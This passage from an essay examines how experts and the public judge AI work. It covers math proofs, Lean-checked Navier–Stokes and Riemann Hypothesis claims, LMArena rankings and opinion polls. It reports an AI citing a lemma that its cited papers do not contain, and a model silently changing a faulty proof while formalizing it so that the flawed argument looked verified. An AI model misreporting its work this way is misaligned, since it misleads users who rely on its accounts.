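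ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to a probability question relied on a lemma that it attributed to earlier papers. The papers don't contain the lemma, and even a slightly weaker version would be a form of an open conjecture. A mathematician who knew the conjecture would have been suspicious immediately, but one who didn't might have accepted the citation as routine.

The referees often found that AI solutions covered the routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments". A reader who can follow only the routine parts will find them careful and mostly correct, and so may trust the rest.

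Even within a specialism, it matters which papers someone has read. The people who posed a question in computability theory needed several days to solve it, but a referee thought that an expert who knew one particular line of work could have done it in a few hours. Another referee wrote that a solution in the theory of von Neumann algebras was understandable only to "the limited number of experts" in the area. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys describes trying to judge a result to which GPT-5.2 had contributed. He had spent four years on exactly that subject and knew more than half the papers in the bibliography, but he still had to reopen his PhD thesis and work for many hours.

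For research-level answers, the important division may be between the few people in a subfield and everyone else, including most other scientists. Scientists from other fields can still follow more of the argument than the general public can, and they are more likely to know whom to ask. But a physicist's approval of an AI result in physics may be worth much less than it appears if the physicist works in a different subfield.

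### Whether specialists come to agree

Defenders of specialists can reply that specialists are slow but do eventually agree, so outsiders only have to wait. The organizers' written summaries of the June round support this, since they describe no solution that one referee passed and another failed. The most serious dispute was over whether to reject a proof outright or ask for major revisions, and either verdict meant the proof had failed. The referees agreed on where the gap was, suspected that the missing statement was true, and spent a lot of time trying to prove it.

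The referees' verdicts weren't fully independent, because they met in person and could ask each other to clarify points of mathematics, though the organizers told them to make their own judgments.

A third round in October 2026 added a penalty for wrong answers so that systems had a reason to leave a question blank. According to First Proof (2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new questions and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, compared with five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. Thirty reviewers graded the solutions in two days, and the results came out within a week. First Proof accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it publishes the solutions and the referees' reports, so other specialists can check the verdicts.

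Specialists took longer to agree where nobody had organized the effort. FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, and the large correction came 19 months later. The two audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* both found many wrong answers but differ on how many. In Hsu's case, the journal's reviewers had already approved the paper, so a reader who waited for peer review would have accepted a criterion that Oppenheim considers mistaken. Specialists may well agree eventually, but an outsider can't reliably tell whether their verdict is final.

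Convergence also depends on having enough specialists to read the answers. The June meeting took up to 60 working days of mathematicians' time for 39 solutions, or about a day and a half for each. In October, GPT-6 Astra produced its ten solutions for $36. At that price, AI systems can produce proofs much faster than the few specialists in each subfield can read them, so specialists may never judge most of them.

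## What machine-checked proofs change

Computers can check proofs much faster than specialists can if the proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean. The person running the check needs no knowledge of the subject. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians came to believe the answers to two of their most famous problems mainly because computers had checked the proofs. In one case, the author admitted that he hadn't mastered parts of his own argument.

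### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, according to a Hindustan Times explainer. Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that they can use in new proofs. A part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof. The kernel is small, and anyone can export a proof and check it with a separate program, as Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Lean* (2026).

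Lean's kernel accepts a step only if it follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. Even 2 + 2 = 4 needs a proof. The number 2 is defined as the number after the number after 0, and addition has two rules: a + 0 = a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. The kernel applies the second rule twice and the first once to get the number after the number after 2, which is 4.

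The earlier false proof that 2 = 1 would fail at the cancellation. Lean's rule for cancelling a common factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. Since a equals b, nobody can prove that a − b isn't zero. An author also can't write that a similar argument covers the second case, because the kernel has to check that argument in full.

Barring bugs, the kernel accepts every valid formal proof that it has the time and memory to process and rejects every invalid one, so its hit rate is 1 and its false acceptance rate is 0, however hard the theorem is.

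In the past, few research proofs went through this check because writing them in Lean took so long. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalizing one page of a textbook proof takes several days or weeks. AI systems can now do much of this work.

### A valid theorem with no content

Lean code compiles if Lean can process all of it without finding an error. This theorem compiles, although it looks like a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis:

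```
theorem riemann (a b : ℕ) (h : 2 * a = 2 * b + 1) :
    RiemannHypothesis := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

In words, if a and b are whole numbers with 2a = 2b + 1, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The last two lines are the proof. The command "exfalso" changes the goal to deriving a contradiction from the assumptions, and "omega", a tool for whole-number arithmetic, finds one. No such a and b exist, because the left side of the equation is even and the right side is odd.

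In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. The kernel therefore correctly accepts this theorem, but nobody can use it, because no two whole numbers satisfy its assumption. The same two lines would also prove that 1 = 0 under that assumption.

While some contradictory assumptions are obvious to anyone, a research theorem might assume a dozen technical conditions on a surface, and perhaps only a specialist would notice that no surface meets them all. One safeguard is to prove in Lean that at least one object satisfies the assumptions.

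A proof can also establish something other than the intended theorem because a definition differs slightly from the usual one. An author can leave a gap with Lean's keyword "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the problem. Checkers can list the gaps and extra axioms automatically, but a person still has to decide whether the definitions are right.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

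The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had found such a breakdown, and published a 166-page paper and a formal proof in Lean. By its account, the system needed 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with an old rule of thumb of 40 hours of human work per textbook page. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours. The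 factor of 20 is a guess, but even a much smaller one would leave a very large gap.

Specialists found the paper very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper doesn't distinguish its important parts from its routine ones. He also said that the Lean code compiled, so mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side" (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*).

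Even after a proof compiles, people have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. A proof checker also can't settle disagreements about which problem mattered. OpenAI says it proved statements C and D of the official Navier-Stokes problem, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

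### The paper and the code don't match

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code doesn't verify the 166-page paper. They begin with a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of it and asked for that argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and returned a proof that compiled. A user could easily have taken the compiled proof as confirmation of the faulty argument.

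They found two mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work. In the first, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the term for a point at distance r from the centre shrinks like 1/r³. The number of points at about that distance grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink like 1/r⁴, which requires one more derivative. The second mismatch concerns the fluid's pressure, for which the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

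The final theorem holds despite the mismatches, because the kernel checked the entire Lean argument, including the weaker bounds. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but the mismatches matter to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse one of its intermediate results, since the Lean check doesn't verify those results.

Such mismatches are likely whenever a company counts any proof that compiles as a success. If a step in the written argument doesn't work, the AI system can still succeed by finding another way to complete the formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop. That result applies to a method that would work on every mathematical text. Specialists can still compare one paper with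 one formal proof, as the three of them did, though they found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

### The case without an outside force

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside. Understanding AI describes this result as stronger than OpenAI's.

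A second explainer in the Hindustan Times, published on 25 November, noted that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that its authors had yet to release. Outsiders can't check the whole argument without it. Searches up to early December found no report of the certificate's release, so for now the claim deserves less confidence than OpenAI's theorem.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced a second result, which few forecasters had expected so soon. He announced that, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely connected with the distribution of the primes, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is ½. If it is true, the primes are distributed about as regularly as they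 can be.

Alpöge's announcement consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. He wrote in the note that he chose the direction, adapting a method that had already solved an analogous problem, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he was releasing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and warned in a footnote that his summary of the parts in which Claude was the expert might make no sense. He published the proof only as Lean code because an ordinary write-up would have been enormous and unreadable.

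The Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof within a day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), applies four criteria from a post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. The post appeared on 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody had tailored the criteria to his proof.

1. **The statement is correct.** Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
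2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** The communities put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file that doesn't depend on Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that his final theorem matches it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, some of them by outside programmers working in different languages.

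The third criterion rules out the trick in the four-line theorem above. A comparison tool would reject that theorem because it adds an assumption about a and b. The fourth guards against malicious code in the proof files that might interfere with the checker. The checkers ran on an inert export that contained only the proof.

The Hindustan Times explainer of 25 November said nobody outside the two teams had yet confirmed that either proof addressed the right statement. This was out of date for the Riemann Hypothesis, because the communities had announced the comparison four days earlier.

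ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds details from Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who kept a public record of the checks. The main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Someone also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got an export file byte-for-byte identical to the original.

An ordinary proof takes much longer to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reported that they were still working through it after the Lean community had finished checking Alpöge's.

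### Where specialists are still needed

Understanding AI writes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This leaves out the possibility of an error in the definitions. If Mathlib's zeta function weren't really the zeta function, every checker would accept the proof and the Riemann Hypothesis would still be open.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three checkers each have a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a certain file, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all three wrongly accept it is then one in a million. If there is also a 1% chance that the formal statement is wrong, the overall risk is about 1%, and more checkers wouldn't reduce it.

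That risk is small for the Riemann Hypothesis because the statement is short, many specialists know the subject, and Mathlib's version existed before the proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A mistaken definition would probably make at least one of them fail, so this is a good test. A new theorem in a small subfield would have fewer people to vet its definitions, and they might be the same people who have no time to read its proof.

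On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had applied Alpöge's method to a wider family of zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code compiles but adds three axioms, which are supposed to be theorems from published papers. Somebody who knows those papers has to confirm that the axioms match them. If one is slightly too strong, the result could be false even though Lean accepts the proof.

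It also takes experts to assess the checkers themselves. Lean has had bugs, as the Hindustan Times notes, so it is useful to have kernels written in several programming languages. These kernels are much more independent of each other than chatbots trained on the same text, and this is the kind of independence Goldman asks for when experts agree. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Few people can assess such a guarantee, but they need to do it only once for each checker, and the guarantee then applies to every theorem the checker accepts.

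### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, but he wasn't satisfied. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians had already built a large body of work that assumed it was true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. The Hindustan Times quotes him and two number theorists who disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published.

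Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge's decision to do so. Using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he argued that Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. Calegari added that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

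Neither Conrad nor Calegari disputes that the theorem is true. Conrad objects that authors have a duty to explain their proofs to other mathematicians, who now have to work out the explanation themselves. Calegari also wants mathematicians to understand the result, and thinks that having the proof lets them start that work. His case is stronger if the explanation comes quickly, and some of it did.

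On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to follow and one of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the 76,000-line version passed independent checks the next day. Both prove the same results as the original, so more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary. Lean makes it safe to cut code this way, because anyone can recheck the proof after each cut.

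Explaining the proof in ordinary language is harder. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo produced a 265-page account with the help of three AI systems, but several intermediate results still lacked a readable proof. Root.cz mentions two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that also relied heavily on AI and that nobody had independently reviewed in full. As with OpenAI's paper, the Lean check doesn't cover the prose, so a reader who understands the mathematics has to check it for mistakes.

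*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)*, an online guide, shows where such a reader should concentrate. It divides the argument into one hard estimate about prime numbers and two fairly standard transformations that turn it into the hypothesis. Its makers checked separately that the estimate implies the hypothesis. That result alone is another "if P, then Q" theorem, which would be useless if the estimate were false. The complete proof also establishes the estimate, and that part presumably contains most of the new ideas.

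On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note meant to explain the core of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Six pages could be enough. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* mentions a 49-page AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed to half a page within weeks. But other readers may still not understand a short explanation written for number theorists.

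Before AI systems could write proofs, people had already verified one without fully understanding it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked Lean users to check a proof of his because he had lingering doubts about it and hardly anyone else knew the area well enough to help. According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. Scholze understood his own argument and could explain it to anyone who asked, but when Alpöge released his proof, no one could explain all of it.

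### What an outsider can check in person

A non-specialist with a powerful computer can repeat the verification. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that dozens of people around the world downloaded Alpöge's 14 files over a weekend and each produced the same export of 61,570,595,788 bytes. Any of them could then run a checker on the export and see whether the checker accepted the proof, which it did. They needed some technical skill, but they didn't need to know number theory or trust Anthropic.

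A machine-checked proof is much better evidence than a chatbot's assurance or a company's benchmark score. Anthropic had just gone public, so it had an unusually strong interest in a spectacular result, but that interest doesn't affect whether an independent checker accepts the proof.

The outsider, however, has seen only that a program accepted a file. They take other people's word that the program is sound, that Mathlib's definition is the right one, and that the problem is hard and important. With a little effort they could read the formal statement, which is short, but they couldn't tell whether the definition of the zeta function it uses was correct.

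The check also doesn't show who found the proof, so it is stronger evidence for the theorem than for the ability of the system said to have produced it. On who found the proof, the public has Alpöge's account of his six weeks with an internal version of Claude. The account is candid about how much each contributed, but outsiders can't repeat the work. The same is true of OpenAI's result. Buckmaster told NPR he believed OpenAI had known more about his and Alpöge's approach than it admitted, while OpenAI denied using their prompts or proofs. Lean can't settle that disagreement, although the answer affects how much the result reveals about what AI can do without help.

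News coverage can add errors, and these can be harder for readers to check than a theorem they can verify on their own computers. In his note, Alpöge mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and many reports repeated the figure. Techno-Science reports that on 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologized for the confusion. MeteoWeb was still presenting the figure as fact in December.

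Anyone who wants an official verdict will have to wait. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two more years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers paying the prize. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has noted that the rules predate AI, and in early December the institute hadn't decided what to do.

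### Fields without a proof checker

Lean can check claims outside pure mathematics if someone can state them exactly. De Moura describes an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and then proved the new version correct for every possible input. Testing could have covered only some inputs. The proof is only as useful as the specification, the formal description of what the program should do, and a programmer has to judge whether that description leaves anything out.

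In physics, a checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of equations, but not that the equations describe the world or answer the question the physicist meant to ask. If Oppenheim is right about Hsu's paper, Lean could have accepted every line of its derivation even though the paper's criterion tests the wrong property.

Medicine has even less that Lean could check. The claim that lung surgery won't cure air trapped under the skin can't be derived from axioms, because it depends on how bodies work and what happened to earlier patients. A computer can verify the arithmetic in a clinical trial, but doctors and statisticians have to judge whether the trial enrolled suitable patients, measured the right outcome and ran for long enough. An AI system could suggest a correct treatment that no one can explain, just as Claude helped find a proof that no one could explain. But there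 would be no file to check, so the evidence that the treatment works would have to come from patients who had tried it.

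## How public judgments of AI progress have been formed

Most people judge AI's progress from the chatbots they have used, the news, and other people's opinions, because they have no direct evidence of how good its work in mathematics or chemistry is. Patients, by comparison, can vouch for a treatment they don't understand if they recover. If people need expertise to recognize expert-level answers, public judgments should lag behind gains that specialists have confirmed. Votes on chatbots, opinion polls and forecasts show this lag in some judgments but not others, and lack of expertise seems to be only one of its causes.

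### Turning votes into a ranking

The largest collection of public judgments about AI answers comes from LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote. By September 2025, visitors had cast more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors.

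The site can't rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that faced weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains, scores each model on its results against the others in the pool. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so the ranking can compare two models even if no one has voted between them.

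Voters' discernment limits how far apart the scores can be. Suppose a voter prefers an answer they would accept as correct to one they would reject, and otherwise picks at random. If A is right a share p_A of the time and B a share p_B, the voter prefers A with probability

1/2 + (h − f)(p_A − p_B)/2

If one model is right 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, the specialist in the earlier table would prefer the better model 67% of the time, and a ranking made by such specialists would put it 123 points ahead. The trusting non-specialist would prefer it 51% of the time, and a ranking made by such non-specialists would put it 7 points ahead.

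About 20,000 votes between the two models would be enough to distinguish 51% from chance, and LMArena collects votes on roughly that scale. But a small preference unrelated to accuracy can easily hide the difference. If voters picked the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model could gain about 35 points by always writing the longer answer.

### Style control and Llama 4

LMArena tries to remove this effect with what it calls style control. It adds the differences in length and formatting to the equation that predicts each vote:

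log-odds of preferring A = s(R_A − R_B) + b₁(L_A − L_B) + b₂(M_A − M_B)

Here L is the length of an answer, M is the amount of formatting such as headings and lists, and s is a constant that sets the scale. The votes determine b₁ and b₂, which measure how much voters like length and formatting. The corrected scores estimate how the models would rank if their answers were equally long and formatted alike. When LMArena introduced the correction in August 2024, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rose.

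Style control can correct too much or too little. A longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, and style control discounts some of that advantage. It also doesn't measure flattery, false confidence or invented evidence, so it wouldn't have corrected for the made-up statistics in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, second on LMArena. The score came from a version of Maverick that people could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said this version was customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena changed its rules, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

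The site asks voters which answer they prefer, and they preferred the customized version's answers, so they hadn't necessarily misjudged anything. But anyone who took second place as a measure of Maverick's ability would have badly overrated it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 versions privately before the release. A company that tests many versions and publishes the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

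### Votes on experts' questions

In November 2025 LMArena launched a ranking, Arena Expert, based on the hardest questions from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 and applying style control to both.

On general questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465, so voters should have preferred Claude about 49% of the time. On expert questions, Claude scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440, so voters should have preferred Claude 65% of the time. Experts saw a larger difference between the models than general users did, as the argument about expertise predicts.

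Reasoning models also did better with experts. The median reasoning model scored 15 points higher on expert questions than on general ones, while the median non-reasoning model scored 9 points lower on expert questions. That difference is modest, since a 24-point lead raises the chance of winning a vote from 50% to only 53%. But the reasoning model o1-preview lost 11 points with experts, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained more without extended reasoning than with it.

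LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The experts' questions may be just as important, because a hard question can reveal a difference between two models that an easy one wouldn't. Since people vote on answers to their own questions, the comparison can't separate the effect of better judgment from that of harder questions. Researchers could separate the two by showing non-specialists the experts' questions with the same pairs of answers. If the non-specialists' votes put Claude and Grok close together again, expertise would be the more likely explanation.

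General users do notice differences between models. In their votes, a model with Grok's score of 1465 should beat one scoring 1300, the minimum for inclusion in the analysis, 72% of the time. Some of that advantage may reflect a more likeable style that the correction missed, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary users see no improvement.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

GPT-5's release in August 2025 is the best-known case of users seeing little gain in a new model. Newport and Marcus took the disappointment as a sign that progress had slowed. Lovely's argument suggests instead that many users couldn't see the gain. The reception also had several causes unrelated to how well users could judge answers.

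Tone was one influence on public judgments of AI progress. GPT-5 reportedly flattered users less than GPT-4o, which OpenAI at first removed from ChatGPT. Thousands of people signed a petition to bring GPT-4o back because they preferred talking to it, but they could still have thought GPT-5 was more capable.

A technical fault also contributed to the early complaints about GPT-5. ChatGPT now automatically sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Altman said the day after the release that this system had been broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Some early complaints were therefore accurate reports of poor answers.

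Expectations probably contributed as well. GPT-5 came out nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, and its name led people to expect a similarly large improvement. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, and the few people who regularly used reasoning models had already seen much of the improvement, which everyone else had missed because they rarely or never used them.

LMArena's later data suggest that there were improvements for experts to see. The models it groups as GPT-5.x, together with OpenAI's o3 and o4 reasoning models, scored 14 to 35 points higher on expert questions than on general ones. The version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT scored 18 points lower on expert questions than on general ones. Relative to GPT-4o, the newer models therefore did 32 to 53 points better in the expert ranking than in the general one. The group includes models released after August 2025, so this isn't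 a clean test of the model that disappointed people.

A better test would be to have one model rewrite GPT-4o's and GPT-5's answers in the same tone, then have users and specialists compare them without labels. If both groups preferred GPT-5's answers, its tone had been the main problem. If only specialists did, a better explanation would be that users couldn't tell which answers were better. Without such a test, the disappointment with GPT-5 is equally weak evidence that progress had slowed and that users couldn't recognize it.

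### Polls about the speed of AI

Visitors to LMArena choose to be there, and people who sign petitions are even less typical, but pollsters interview samples meant to represent the whole population. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. YouGov (2026) asked in two polls that May whether it was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar question from a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

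| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | What people compared the pace with | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, 1,397 US adults | What they had expected | 51% faster, 38% about as fast, 8% not as fast |
| YouGov | 9–11 May, Americans | What they thought right | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June, Americans | What they thought right | 65% too fast, 22% about right, 1% too slow |
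| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 US adults | What they thought right | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |

Few Americans seem to think that AI has stalled. Only 8% told Quinnipiac that it was developing more slowly than they had expected, which counts against the conclusion that public judgments lag behind progress, at least judgments about speed. Graduates and non-graduates gave almost the same answers, with 53% and 50% saying that AI was developing faster than they had expected, although a degree is a poor measure of expertise in any particular field.

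The question YouGov and AP-NORC asked is more about policy than progress. A person can say that AI is moving too fast because of job losses, data centres or distrust of the companies, without believing that this year's models are better than last year's. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), for example, a truck driver in Minnesota imagined self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night, and mentioned the film *Terminator*. He gave good reasons for concern without having checked any AI answers.

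Public opinion lags more clearly on questions about ability. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 43% of Americans said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same, and 17% said it was better. By then AI models had outscored specialists on graduate science questions and scored almost perfectly on olympiad proofs. But YouGov didn't say which humans or which kind of reasoning it meant. Someone who had watched a chatbot fail at a simple puzzle could reasonably have chosen "worse", as could a specialist who had seen AI agents write two machine-learning papers that reviewers rejected.

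In a survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) has repeatedly asked whether AI does particular tasks better than people. The share who said it did rose for only one task, helping students with homework or studying, from 26% to 29%. Attitudes towards AI, which had improved for two years, also cooled in 2026. People who have come to dislike AI may rate its work lower, so a question about performance can partly measure how people feel about AI.

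Public exposure to AI has increased quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% who said in 2024 that they had ever used one. Pew changed the wording between the two surveys, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 37% of Americans had used AI to research topics they were curious about, and that share rose to 51% a year later.

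Trust in AI didn't rise as its use grew. In April 2025, 22% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, and in March 2026, 21% did. Models became more accurate over that year. Trust could have stayed flat because people couldn't tell, or because they noticed the better answers but also read more alarming news. Polls about general trust also don't show how people treat a particular answer. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, readers accepted most of the low-accuracy medical answers, though they didn't know that AI had written them.

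Attitudes toward the same technology can also move in opposite directions. Worldwide, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In the United States, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The periods don't quite match, but people in different countries use many of the same chatbots, so the quality of the answers is unlikely to explain the difference.

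### Forecasts by the public, experts and superforecasters

Dated forecasts are easier to check against events than opinions about whether AI is moving too fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments).

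One question used a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR times human experts on software tasks and works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 80%. When the survey began, the best model's limit was 1.5 hours. The institute asked how high this limit would be by the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. The last column below shows how long each doubling of the limit would take after 2026 if both of a group's median forecasts came true, counting each year from its midpoint.

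| Group | Limit at the end of 2026 | Year for eight hours | Implied time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | about 7.4 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | about 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | about 1.3 years |

The three groups' forecasts were close for 2026 and then diverged by up to nine years. The public expected the limit to double in about eight months and then take more than a decade to rise from three hours to eight. The two medians may reflect different people's answers, so individual respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent. Still, many people seem to have been able to extend a recent trend for a few months but not to have expected it to continue. METR reported a limit of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed, so one model had already passed the public's median forecast for the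 year.

The public also changed its mind least. Nine months earlier, the institute had asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. The public lagged behind the specialists, although nobody yet knows whose forecast is right.

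Lack of expertise in AI can't be the whole reason, because superforecasters made the boldest forecast for eight-hour tasks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that they qualify through their accuracy on geopolitical questions. They don't need training in computer science. They are practised at finding and weighing published evidence, which is what Goldman recommends to novices.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained how he forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The biggest influence on his forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide how seriously to take Hassabis,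 and didn't try to assess the mathematics himself. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about 20%.

### When the forecasters were too slow

Superforecasters and specialists still underestimated what AI would do in mathematics. Understanding AI reports that after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Alpöge released his proof of one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, on 20 November. The mathematician Terence Tao, who could judge the problem's difficulty better than almost anyone, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

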